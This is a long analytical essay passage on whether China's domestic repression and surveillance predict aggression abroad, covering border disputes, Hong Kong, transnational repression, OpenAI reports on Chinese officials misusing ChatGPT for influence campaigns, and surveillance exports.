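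In the larger survey, 37.3% supported attacking the country that respected human rights, and 47.9% supported attacking the one that did not. Support for attacking the abusive country was almost the same whether it was an American ally (about 46%) or not (about 47%). As in the original experiments, people saw the abusive country as more threatening and had fewer moral objections to attacking it.

A single sentence about how the country treated its own people made a difference of more than ten percentage points, although both groups knew equally little about the country's motives. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since it makes sense to be somewhat more wary of repressive states if they do start somewhat more disputes. But part of it came from moral judgement, and deserving punishment does not make a government more likely to attack.

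Readers who feel more threatened by China after reading about the camps in Xinjiang therefore have good reason to ask what they have learned about China's plans for other countries. If they can't name anything, they may have reacted as the people in the survey did. The experiments involved only Americans, so they don't show whether people elsewhere, including in China, reason this way about the United States.

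### Digital repression and cyber conflict

Most of the studies of repression and conflict use data that end between 2001 and 2004, before the IJOP or large-scale facial recognition existed. They also measure repression mainly by killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, so a government that monitored its whole population but rarely committed these abuses could score quite well.

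There is much less evidence on digital repression. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, by Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati, defines it as a state's coercive use of information and communication technology to control challengers. It includes online surveillance, biometric monitoring, misinformation, internet shutdowns and state hacking. Democracies use some of these methods too. Steinberg and colleagues write that very little is known about how such technology affects the way states behave in the long run.

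They do offer some reasons to expect digital surveillance to change how governments repress. It makes finding opponents cheaper, and it is easier to hide than mass arrests, so it may draw less criticism from abroad. Setting it up can still be expensive. The authorities in Xinjiang reportedly budgeted more than $1 billion for monitoring and detaining Uyghurs in the first quarter of 2017. Once a state has paid for the equipment and trained the staff, using the same method again costs less, so the state is more likely to keep using it.

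This idea of habit is narrower than the one in the studies of war. Practising torture doesn't teach a state to invade its neighbours, and cameras in Kashgar don't help it attack a power grid in Europe. Hacking is different, because the skills needed to break into a dissident's phone in Shanghai also work on a phone in Berlin. If digital repression does spread across borders, it would probably appear first as surveillance of exiles and theft of data. The dispute database would miss most of that, since it records threats and uses of military force, and governments that discover spyware on a phone seldom respond by sending troops to the border.

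## Has China's concern with control at home made it more aggressive toward its neighbours?

China's dealings with its neighbours are a more direct test of how its government acts when it feels threatened at home than averages across many countries. Since 1949 the People's Republic has disputed territory with every country on its land border, sometimes while its army was putting down a revolt or its people were starving. If insecurity at home made the Party aggressive, those should have been the most dangerous years for its neighbours.

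### Land in exchange for help against rebels

In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. China offered to compromise in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the contested land, and 15 of the 17 ended in a settlement. The 17 included every dispute on its land border but only one of the four over small offshore islands or island groups, and none of those over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau.

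A government with a border dispute can usually wait, which keeps its claim alive without risking war. Fravel argues that waiting becomes more harmful to the government when people near the border rebel, because the neighbour can shelter the rebels, arm them or let them cross. The government may then give up land in return for the neighbour's help, such as sealing the border, handing over rebel leaders or recognising the government's rule over the region.

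China became more willing to settle its borders with Nepal and Burma after the Tibetan revolt of 1959. It had turned down Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, and its talks with Burma had stalled the following year. The revolt spread across most of Tibet, whose border was almost undefended, and by March 1960 China had reached preliminary agreements with both countries. It got 18% of the land it disputed with Burma and 6% of the land it disputed with Nepal. Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory. In May 1960, the Chinese army's general staff wrote that calming the south-west quickly would require stability outside the border as well as inside it.

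Other compromises also came in clusters. In 1962, when famine had weakened China and more than 60,000 Kazakhs were fleeing Xinjiang for the Soviet Union, it opened border talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan. After the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, it made concessions to the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam. It made no new offers between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s.

A few cases don't fit. China divided two river islands with Russia in 2004 without any unrest to explain it. It also made no concessions during the worst years of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his own party and officials. Fravel argues that this was because Mao had started the chaos deliberately and the foreign ministry had largely stopped working.

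### The settlement with Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan became independent in December 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed, and inherited a dispute with China over 2,420 square kilometres. China could have bargained hard with such a new and much smaller country. But bombings, assassinations and clashes with the police were spreading in Xinjiang, just across the border, and Kazakhstan had a Uyghur population of its own.

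China and Kazakhstan began border talks in 1992, signed their main agreement in 1994 and signed supplementary ones later in the decade. China received about 22% of the disputed land, or roughly 530 square kilometres, and Kazakhstan kept the remaining 1,890 or so. Kazakhstan also sent suspected separatists back to China, dissolved political parties, closed newspapers and arrested suspected militants. In a leaked 1996 document, the Party's Central Committee told officials to use diplomacy to make neighbouring countries "limit and weaken" separatist activity on their soil.

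That document shows what Beijing wanted, but it dates from two years after the main agreement. The two countries might have begun talks even without the unrest, because a new state needs to know where its borders are. The unrest explains China's generosity better than it explains the timing.

The percentage of a claim that China gave up can overstate its generosity. China claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains from Tajikistan and settled for 1,000, giving up 96% of its claim. But the claim dated from the nineteenth century, and Tajikistan still had to hand over land.

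Even so, these settlements don't fit the expectation that repression at home produces aggression abroad. China made peace with neighbouring countries because it was repressing Uyghurs and Tibetans. Uyghur activists in Kazakhstan were among those who suffered as a result. Fravel calls such behaviour peaceful but says its source is "not necessarily benign".

### When China used force

China has also fought several of its neighbours. Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, counted 16 uses of force across six of the 23 disputes and found that China had seized less than 3% of all the territory it had contested.

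Fravel argues that China usually fought when it thought it was losing a territorial dispute, either because a rival was occupying more of the land or because the local military balance was shifting against it. On land, it used force against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were strong enough to challenge it, and left its weaker neighbours alone. Trouble at home was a secondary cause, because leaders who already felt weak tended to assume that foreigners were taking advantage of them.

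The 1962 war with India shows both effects of insecurity in a single year. Between 1959 and 1961 China set up posts in the western Himalayas to control another 4,600 square kilometres of disputed land. India responded with dozens of posts of its own, some of them behind Chinese positions. By then China was recovering from the famine, had only just suppressed the Tibetan revolt and was expecting an attack from Taiwan. Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, complained that the Americans, the government in Taiwan and the Soviet leaders were all exploiting China's difficulties. In October, after India again refused to talk without preconditions, China attacked along the disputed border. It announced a withdrawal the next month.

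In the same year, China gave up about 12,000 square kilometres of its claim against Mongolia and made concessions to North Korea and Pakistan. China was equally insecure in each case, but those countries were willing to settle, while India was advancing and would not negotiate on China's terms. Weakness at home made China more eager for stable borders, and it was prepared to get them by concession or by force.

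Insecurity is much harder to find behind some of China's other conflicts:

| Conflict | Main cause | Was insecurity at home a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | American-led forces approached the Chinese border | Probably in part, since the Party had held power for only a year |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Growing US military support for Taiwan | Little sign of it |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Further US support for Taiwan | Domestic politics affected the timing, as Mao wanted to rally people behind the Great Leap Forward |
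| India, 1962 | New Indian posts on disputed land | Yes, it made the Indian advance seem more threatening |
| Soviet border, 1969 | A Soviet military build-up | Historians disagree |
| Paracel Islands, 1974 | Competition for islands and oil | No sign of it |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia | No sign of it |
| Spratly Islands, 1988 | Rivals' occupation of reefs and islands | No sign of it |
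| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Taiwan's moves towards independence and US support for them | Little sign of it |

The chapter *The New Balance in Asia* in *Three and a Half Powers* discusses Korea and the 1962 war together as cases in which hostile forces came close to China's borders. The Party's fear of enemies at home may have added to its alarm in 1950, but a government secure at home might also have fought to keep an American army away from its border.

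The 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union is the best candidate for a war meant to unite the country. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a river island in March, a month before a Party congress, and the historian Li Danhui thinks Mao wanted to bring the Party together and end the radical phase of the Cultural Revolution. Fravel argues in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023) that Mao would have acted in 1967, when the disorder was worse, if he had wanted unity, and that the Soviet Union had given him a better reason by doubling its forces near the border. The point about 1967 is not decisive, because Mao was still encouraging parts of the upheaval then and had more reason to want unity in 1969. But the Soviet build-up was real, and both motives may have mattered.

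China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 comes closest to an attempt to dictate to a neighbour. The two countries had a border dispute, but Fravel leaves the invasion out of his 16 cases because China's main purpose was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion. China wanted to punish Vietnam for its recent invasion of Cambodia, and withdrew its troops after about a month. In these cases, harsher repression at home did not go with more aggression abroad. China invaded Vietnam just as Deng Xiaoping was loosening the Party's grip on the economy and daily life, and it had earlier conceded land to Nepal and Burma while crushing Tibet.

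### Quarrels that distract from trouble at home

Chinese leaders could also start disputes abroad to win support at home, but cross-national studies have found little evidence for this theory, known as diversion. Fravel finds almost no wars or violent crises of this kind in China's history. After Tiananmen, Deng called for calm and repaired relations with much of Asia. When the Shanghai stock market fell by almost 45% between June 2015 and February 2016, the government concentrated on propping up the market. *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) likewise finds that Chinese leaders have tended to moderate their foreign policy during domestic turmoil, though their language has sometimes been harsh.

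Fravel thinks surveillance is one reason the Chinese government has less need of a foreign enemy to distract protesters, since the police can trace them quickly, as they did in November 2022.

There is some evidence on the other side. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* examines more than 3,000 dealings between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. It finds that China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States when Shanghai share prices fell by 5% to 15%. It suggests that members of the elite owned many of the shares and resented their losses, so the leader started a dispute to become more popular and harder to remove. This motive may account for as much as 40% of the disputes that China started with the United States.

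These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Brookings data include disputes much milder than war. Diversion typically meant angry public statements and obstruction at the United Nations. These disputes faded within months, and Chinese diplomats were usually repairing the damage in private by the following month. The threat to the leader also came from other powerful people in the Party, whom street cameras do little to control.

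Fravel does expect domestic trouble to make China more dangerous by making its leaders more sensitive to challenges from abroad. In September 2012, shortly before a difficult change of leadership in Beijing, the Japanese government bought three of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. China's leaders seem to have believed that Japan was exploiting a moment of weakness. They began regularly patrolling the waters around the islands, allowed anti-Japanese protests in many cities and froze high-level relations for several years.

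### The sea, the Indian border and Taiwan

Trading land for help against rebels doesn't work in disputes at sea. The Spratly Islands have no rebels against Beijing, and the Philippines has no Uyghur militants to hand over. Holding on to a claim also takes little effort, so China has had little reason to compromise in these disputes.

China's conduct at sea has changed without any clear link to unrest at home. Zhang (2019), in *Cautious Bully*, found that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, refrained from coercion between 2000 and 2006, and resumed it from 2007, mostly by non-military means such as economic sanctions. The return to coercion came before the riots in Tibet in 2008 and in Xinjiang in 2009, so they cannot have caused it. Fravel (2015), in *Things Fall Apart*, wrote that China's pursuit of its maritime claims had begun to undo its earlier success in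 improving relations with its neighbours.

Control at home may be making China less willing to compromise in its land border disputes. Fravel predicted in 2005 that, as the state grew stronger in its border regions, unrest would give it less reason to make concessions in its remaining disputes with India and Bhutan. By 2020 China controlled Tibet and Xinjiang much more tightly than it had in 1959 or 1962. In June of that year, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. The clash is consistent with Fravel's prediction, although rivalry over roads and patrols might have caused it anyway.

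If Fravel is right, surveillance affects China's foreign policy. A government that can watch every village near the border needs less help from its neighbours with policing, so it has less reason to give up its territorial claims. This makes China harder to bargain with over land it already claims.

China's pressure on Taiwan has depended mainly on events in Taiwan and Washington. Support for independence among Taiwanese rose from 8% to 27% between 1989 and 1994, and in 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president visit. China responded with military exercises and missile tests. When Taiwan's presidents seemed to move towards independence in 1999 and 2002, Washington quickly made clear that it did not support them, and China did not use force.

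Domestic politics still helps explain why Taiwan matters so much. According to APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the Party's legitimacy rests on sovereignty, security and development. When these conflict, the Party may sacrifice one for another, as when it gave up land to make its border regions more secure. But Taiwan is so central to the Party's claim to defend China's sovereignty that foreign pressure tends to make the Party less flexible.

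Weiss doesn't think China is determined to dominate the world. She points out that Beijing has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears sanctions, and that it works with foreign governments of all political kinds. Her account is more useful for identifying the issues on which China will be stubborn than for predicting when it will fight, since the same three priorities can justify a concession or a threat.

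Control at home might also make a war over Taiwan look less risky. A chapter of *The Boiling Moat*, from the Hoover Institution, argues that well-meant efforts to avoid provoking Beijing could make Xi more optimistic about what China would gain and lose in a war. The chapter is about deterrence, but surveillance could have a similar effect if Xi expects the police to contain public anger over casualties or food shortages.

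### The case that China is not aggressive

Some opponents of an AI race say China is not an aggressive country. They point out that it has one official military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea, whereas the United States has hundreds of bases and many allies. They also say China has hardly ever backed foreign coups and has never attacked a country it did not border.

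The last claim is wrong. A Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century, and in 1974 China fought South Vietnam, with which it shared no land border, for control of the Paracels. But the Party has no record of distant invasions.

Critics reply that attacking only neighbours is no sign of restraint, since a state could conquer most of a continent one neighbour at a time. This is a good objection to the argument about borders, but it describes China less well. China withdrew from most of the land it took from India in 1962, and it left Vietnam in 1979 without annexing it.

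Tibet is the main exception. The Chinese army occupied it in 1950 and 1951, but it is not among Fravel's 23 disputes, which concern China's borders with other states. Many Tibetans regard the occupation as the conquest of a neighbouring country. On that view, the figure of less than 3% leaves out by far the largest piece of land the Party has taken by force outside the territory it inherited from the civil war.

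Another reply is that China stayed close to home because its navy was too weak to go anywhere else. A country's failure to attack places it cannot reach is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. In 1895 the United States had a small army and few interests overseas, but within four years it had taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain.

Weakness explains much of China's restraint at sea but very little of its restraint on land. China compromised with Nepal, Laos and Kazakhstan, though it was far stronger than any of them. It settled or made offers in eight disputes during the 1990s, while its power was growing rapidly. Fravel also found that China had made no new territorial demands in the two decades before 2005. This record is better evidence of limited aims than the absence of wars in Africa or South America, although aims can change as a country's power grows.

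### Hong Kong after 2020

Hong Kong is a different kind of evidence, because China already had sovereignty there. In 1984 it promised Britain that the territory would keep its economic system and way of life for 50 years after the handover in 1997. Fravel does not consider this much of a compromise, since Beijing had its own reasons to leave the institutions alone, including protecting investment from Hong Kong.

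That calculation changed after huge protests in Hong Kong in 2019. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that set penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The following year it changed the electoral system so that voters directly elected only 20 of the legislature's 90 members, down from 35 of 70, and a committee vetted every candidate. The pro-democracy newspaper *Apple Daily* closed after police arrested its editors and the authorities froze its assets. In November 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition figures to prison for up to ten years over an unofficial primary election.

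What happened in Hong Kong matters for Taiwan because Beijing has long offered it a version of the same arrangement, "one country, two systems". Beijing cut back the autonomy it had promised Hong Kong once residents used their freedoms to challenge the Party. The authorities there relied on courts and new election rules rather than mass detention camps, but Hong Kong had no army of its own and Chinese troops were already stationed there. Taiwan has 23 million people, its own army and three decades of competitive presidential elections, so the Party would probably face much stronger resistance there.

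People in Taiwan therefore have good reason to distrust promises of autonomy. People in Japan or Australia can learn much less about their own future from Hong Kong, because the Party would have had reason to impose the 2020 law whether it wanted only Taiwan or wanted to dominate Asia.

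## How does the party-state use surveillance and AI against people outside China?

China got help against exiles and rebels through its border deals with Kazakhstan and Nepal. The party-state also pursues people abroad itself, often through the same police who watch and detain people at home. These police can't simply arrest someone in Tokyo or Berlin. Their choice of targets there, and how far they go, are more direct evidence of the Party's aims abroad than the camps in Xinjiang.

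### The "cyber special operations"

One of the most detailed accounts of this work comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which describes a ChatGPT account that the company had banned. The user was associated with Chinese law enforcement and mainly asked the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against the Party's critics in China and abroad.

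According to one of these status reports, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province. Others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, posting on more than 300 foreign platforms, and listed over 100 tactics. Operators flooded critical conversations with irrelevant posts, hacked livestreams and sent platforms false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. They used AI, mostly models they ran on their own computers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, to profile targets, translate and write posts.

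Some of the work went beyond social media. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Operators had also forged documents from an American county court to persuade a platform to take something down. A security official noted that the operators never finished that attempt but said it showed potential.

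In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region. The plan had six parts:

- posting and spreading negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents
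- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing public anger at American tariffs and away from China
- spreading favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but not Inner Mongolia, although Takaichi's remarks about the region had prompted the campaign.

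### What investigators could check

The status report named a Japanese hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found that it had appeared from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about American tariffs. In November a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared, and one YouTube channel put both versions under the same video.

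Investigators also linked the campaign to earlier harassment. An X account that used the hashtag in November had posted nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The replies insulted Li and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group whose research he had quoted. The user had named both as targets.

Other claims matched older events. The user described spreading a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to suggest that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. In 2024, OpenAI had linked a site with the same phrase as its logo to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network.

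The matches with the rumour and the website are weaker evidence, because anyone who followed the news could have known about both. The hashtag is better evidence, because the user described it at about the time it first appeared.

The user is the only source for the number of operators, the teams in other provinces, the forged court documents and the fake immigration officials. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that there is evidence of only one account. Chinese officials often exaggerate in reports to their superiors, and this user may have done the same. But the status reports also recorded failures. According to one, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. According to another, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days. An official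 who was inventing successes would probably have left these figures out.

The claims also resemble a 2023 case in which American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with harassing dissidents through fake accounts and disrupting their online meetings. The officers were in China and have not stood trial.

OpenAI is an interested party. It competes with Chinese AI companies and presents its threat reports as a defence of "democratic AI". Outsiders can look for the hashtags and accounts in its screenshots, but they have to rely on the company's account of what the user typed.

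The campaign against Takaichi had very little effect. The YouTube videos got at most four views each, and the most popular Pixiv meme got 108. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* notes that she went on to win an election in a landslide. Harassment may do more damage to dissidents, who have fewer people to protect them. The user claimed that some had lost followers, posted less or given up.

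Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

### OpenAI's other Chinese cases

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more groups of banned accounts. The first probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often with links to real news stories. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, but it refused.

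The second group produced cartoons of Donald Trump that attacked American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to leave out Xi Jinping. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked. They also wanted to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it.

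Hardly anyone responded to either campaign. OpenAI gave the second the lowest rating on a six-point scale for how far an influence operation spreads.

OpenAI has a larger interest in this case than in the Takaichi one because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. A network connected to the second group had also spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI acknowledges that the American debate about data centres is legitimate and that the operators were exploiting worries people already had. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unfamiliar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

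Two cases from 2025 more closely resemble China's surveillance at home. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes sales pitches for software that would search foreign social media for calls for protests about human rights in China. The sellers claimed to have sent the software's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this.

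OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the other case, in which a user asked for a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people with a connection to Uyghurs. The software would do almost what the IJOP does in Xinjiang. But the proposal may have concerned travel within China, and OpenAI found no proof that anyone built the system. OpenAI originally said the user was "likely connected to a government entity". In its June 2026 report, it dropped "likely" and attributed the request to "Chinese government entities", without giving new evidence.

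All these cases come from people who chose to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. Most of the police work described in the status reports used Chinese models, which OpenAI cannot monitor, so OpenAI's reports are little help in estimating how common such operations are.

### Relatives, police stations and deportations

Researchers use the term "transnational repression" for a government's threats, harassment or force against its critics or emigrants in other countries. The longest count comes from Freedom House, which for decades received much of its money from the US government. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports that Freedom House recorded 1,375 physical incidents, such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations, between 2014 and 2025. China was responsible for 319 of them, or 23%, more than any other country, according to CIVICUS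 Lens' *Transnational repression*. The true total is probably much higher, because researchers can count only the cases that become public.

The count also leaves out threats against relatives who still live in China, one of the most common methods. ICIJ's *About China Targets investigation* describes journalists' interviews with 105 people whom the Chinese authorities had targeted overseas. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated and interrogated family members in China, in several cases within hours of a protest abroad. Sixty believed someone had followed or watched them in their new country, and 22 had faced threats or assaults from civilians who openly supported the Party. The journalists chose people who were already targets, so these figures don't show how common such experiences are among emigrants.

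Pressuring relatives is the clearest way the Party uses its control at home to reach people abroad. Once police learn who attended a protest in Berlin, they can visit that person's parents in Kashgar. This works because the police already control where the parents live, so it would not work against a German protester with no family in China.

Beijing has also had people working for it inside other countries. In 2022 Safeguard Defenders reported that Chinese police forces had set up more than 100 "service stations" in 53 countries, and that some had helped persuade people to return to China. Beijing said volunteers ran the stations to help Chinese citizens with paperwork such as driving licences. Some stations probably did little else, but in 2024 a man in New York pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an illegal agent of the Chinese government in connection with a station in Manhattan.

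Much of the remaining pressure depends on foreign governments. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportation had helped the country avoid "retaliation from China". In the following months, China promised money for Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries, and Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan suggest that such interests may have influenced the decision.

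Chinese leaders also benefit when foreign police suppress protests during their visits. ICIJ (2025) found that local police infringed the rights of dozens of protesters during at least seven of Xi's 31 foreign trips between 2019 and 2024, often detaining activists for spurious reasons.

### Monitoring opinion along the Belt and Road

The AI models that the state is funding to monitor minority languages in China may also be used abroad. Ryan and colleagues found that a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing collects online material from minority regions and from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. The laboratory wants to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment, give early warnings and support decisions. The laboratory's description does not distinguish between monitoring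 people in China and people in other countries.

Kazakh, Uyghur and Tibetan are spoken both inside and outside China, so a model that can interpret an angry conversation in Xinjiang could also interpret one in Almaty or Istanbul. Almost two million people speak Kazakh in China and 13 million in Kazakhstan. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan speakers in India and Nepal.

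A 2022 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence gave security reasons for such work, saying that language barriers in Belt and Road countries held back counter-terrorism, "maintaining stability" and the analysis of public opinion, both in China and in neighbouring countries. Kevin Zhang, a researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, developed language software for the crackdown in Xinjiang and later turned to opinion monitoring for Belt and Road countries. In 2021 he said the monitoring could cover languages including Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian, as well as Uyghur, Tibetan and Cantonese.

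Fear of separatists in Xinjiang or Tibet does not easily explain the work on Hindi and Indonesian. That work suggests a wider interest in what people in other countries think, which could serve trade, diplomacy or intelligence as well as repression. Many governments study foreign opinion, and translation software has many harmless uses. Chinese researchers also have good reason to mention the Belt and Road in funding applications, since it is one of Xi's favourite projects.

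There is therefore stronger evidence of what these laboratories want to do than of what anyone has done. A platform that detects discontent in Jakarta would not give Beijing the power to delete Indonesian posts or send police to the people who wrote them. Such a platform would be most dangerous to exiles with relatives in China.

### AI-assisted espionage

Chinese hackers have reportedly used an American AI model to carry out heavily automated attacks on businesses and governments. The February 2026 OpenAI report also describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access. One user also asked how to install face-swapping software.

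This spying may do serious harm, but it is weak evidence that a state is repressive or seeks dominance. Almost every government that can spy on others does so, including governments that treat their own citizens well. The United States, for example, monitored Angela Merkel's phone while she was chancellor of Germany, a US ally. A state seeking only security would be about as likely to spy as one seeking dominance.

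The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) reports that Taiwanese authorities charged company executives in July 2026 with helping China's cyber spies target the ICIJ's network of journalists. Stealing from journalists who investigate the persecution of exiles serves the same purpose as threatening the exiles.

### How far each kind of target goes beyond regime security

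Emigrants and dissidents are the easiest targets to explain, because regime security is reason enough for the party-state to pursue them. Li Ying became known for sharing news and videos of the 2022 protests in China, and Uyghur exiles speak publicly about the camps. From the Party's point of view, these people might help organise opposition inside China or damage the government's reputation there. Pursuing them still violates the laws of the countries where they live.

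Foreign critics are harder to pressure, because many have never lived under the Party and have no relatives it can threaten. Examples include Safeguard Defenders and RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. Sheives, Cooley and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing the Limits*, a study for the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, that Chinese pressure led to the cancellation of the 2026 conference. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. The company did not say what the petition was about, and ChatGPT found only public information that did not include the organisers' names.

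These cases show that if the Party considers any criticism of its rule a threat to regime security, it can justify putting pressure on anyone in the world who speaks about China. They support the proponents' argument better than the camps do, because they concern foreigners. Even so, the Party's demand is fairly narrow. It wants these people to be silent about China, and it has shown much less interest in what they say about their own governments.

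Campaigns against foreign officials go furthest beyond protecting the regime's security. The one against Takaichi started after she criticised Chinese rule in Inner Mongolia, but most of it concerned immigration, prices and tariffs in Japan. The operators were trying to damage a politician who was about to lead the country. The campaigns about tariffs and data centres had even less to do with dissent in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes posts attacking Vietnam over the environment in the South China Sea, where China and Vietnam have competing claims.

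Some of what these operators do serves trade, territorial claims and competition with the United States, so regime security alone can't explain all of it. But a government can try to weaken a rival without seeking lasting power to dictate to it. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic, and few people would take that as evidence that the United States planned to rule the country. The attempt to influence who led Japan is more worrying. It would be much stronger evidence that China wants dominance if China had a preferred candidate and terms for that candidate to follow, but the status reports mention neither.

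### Other governments that pursue critics abroad

At least 54 governments have used transnational repression since 2014, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan. Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* lists Tajikistan and Cambodia among the worst offenders, and neither has any prospect of dominating other countries. East African governments have helped one another seize opponents before elections. Kenya admitted helping Ugandan agents take the opposition leader Kizza Besigye from Nairobi in 2024. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, and American courts have convicted men over an Iranian plot to murder an activist in the United States.

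These governments mostly pursue their own opponents abroad, and fear of those opponents is enough to explain why so many of them do it. The fact that China does it too is therefore little evidence that it seeks dominance. Some of these governments are weak, but their choice of victims is a better guide than their weakness to what they would do with more power. Russia is also a leading offender and has invaded Ukraine, but the war is far better evidence of its ambitions than its pursuit of exiles.

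China's online campaigns are not exceptional either. OpenAI's next cases involved Russia and Iran. In October 2026 it banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America and tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in category 5, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The Chinese campaign about tariffs was in category 1.

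China differs from Tajikistan mainly in how much it can offer or threaten. Host governments helped in 780 of the 1,219 incidents that Freedom House had recorded by the end of 2024, and few countries can punish a refusal as severely as China can. When Thailand handed over 40 people to avoid retaliation, Beijing came close to dictating a decision to a foreign government. Fear of exiles can explain that pressure, because the 40 had fled from the Party, but it would not explain Beijing's actions if it began using the same leverage to choose Thai ministers or write Thai laws.

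## Who buys Chinese surveillance systems, and when?

Many governments use Chinese surveillance systems on their own people. Anthropic says these exports strengthen autocrats. Whether they do depends partly on the buyers, who may want the equipment for reasons that have little to do with Beijing.

A common purchase is a safe city system, a package of cameras, software and a command centre sold to a city or its police. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and two other economists studied the wider trade in surveillance AI. The same four also studied police purchases of facial recognition inside China. The April 2025 version of the trade paper covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Some figures may still change, because Kao lists it as a working paper that the American Economic Review has invited them to resubmit.

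### Counting the deals

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the economists looked for deals in company announcements and news reports. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 index of AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and at least one research assistant checked each source. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

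They then searched the website and news coverage of every company in the index, which gave them another 15,351 sources. Feldstein's interest in surveillance states might have skewed his choice of companies, so they also searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. To check how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two.

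IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* argued that Feldstein's index misjudged how much different countries use AI surveillance and listed the wrong suppliers. The trade study is less open to these objections because it used the index only to find sources, and a person confirmed each deal.

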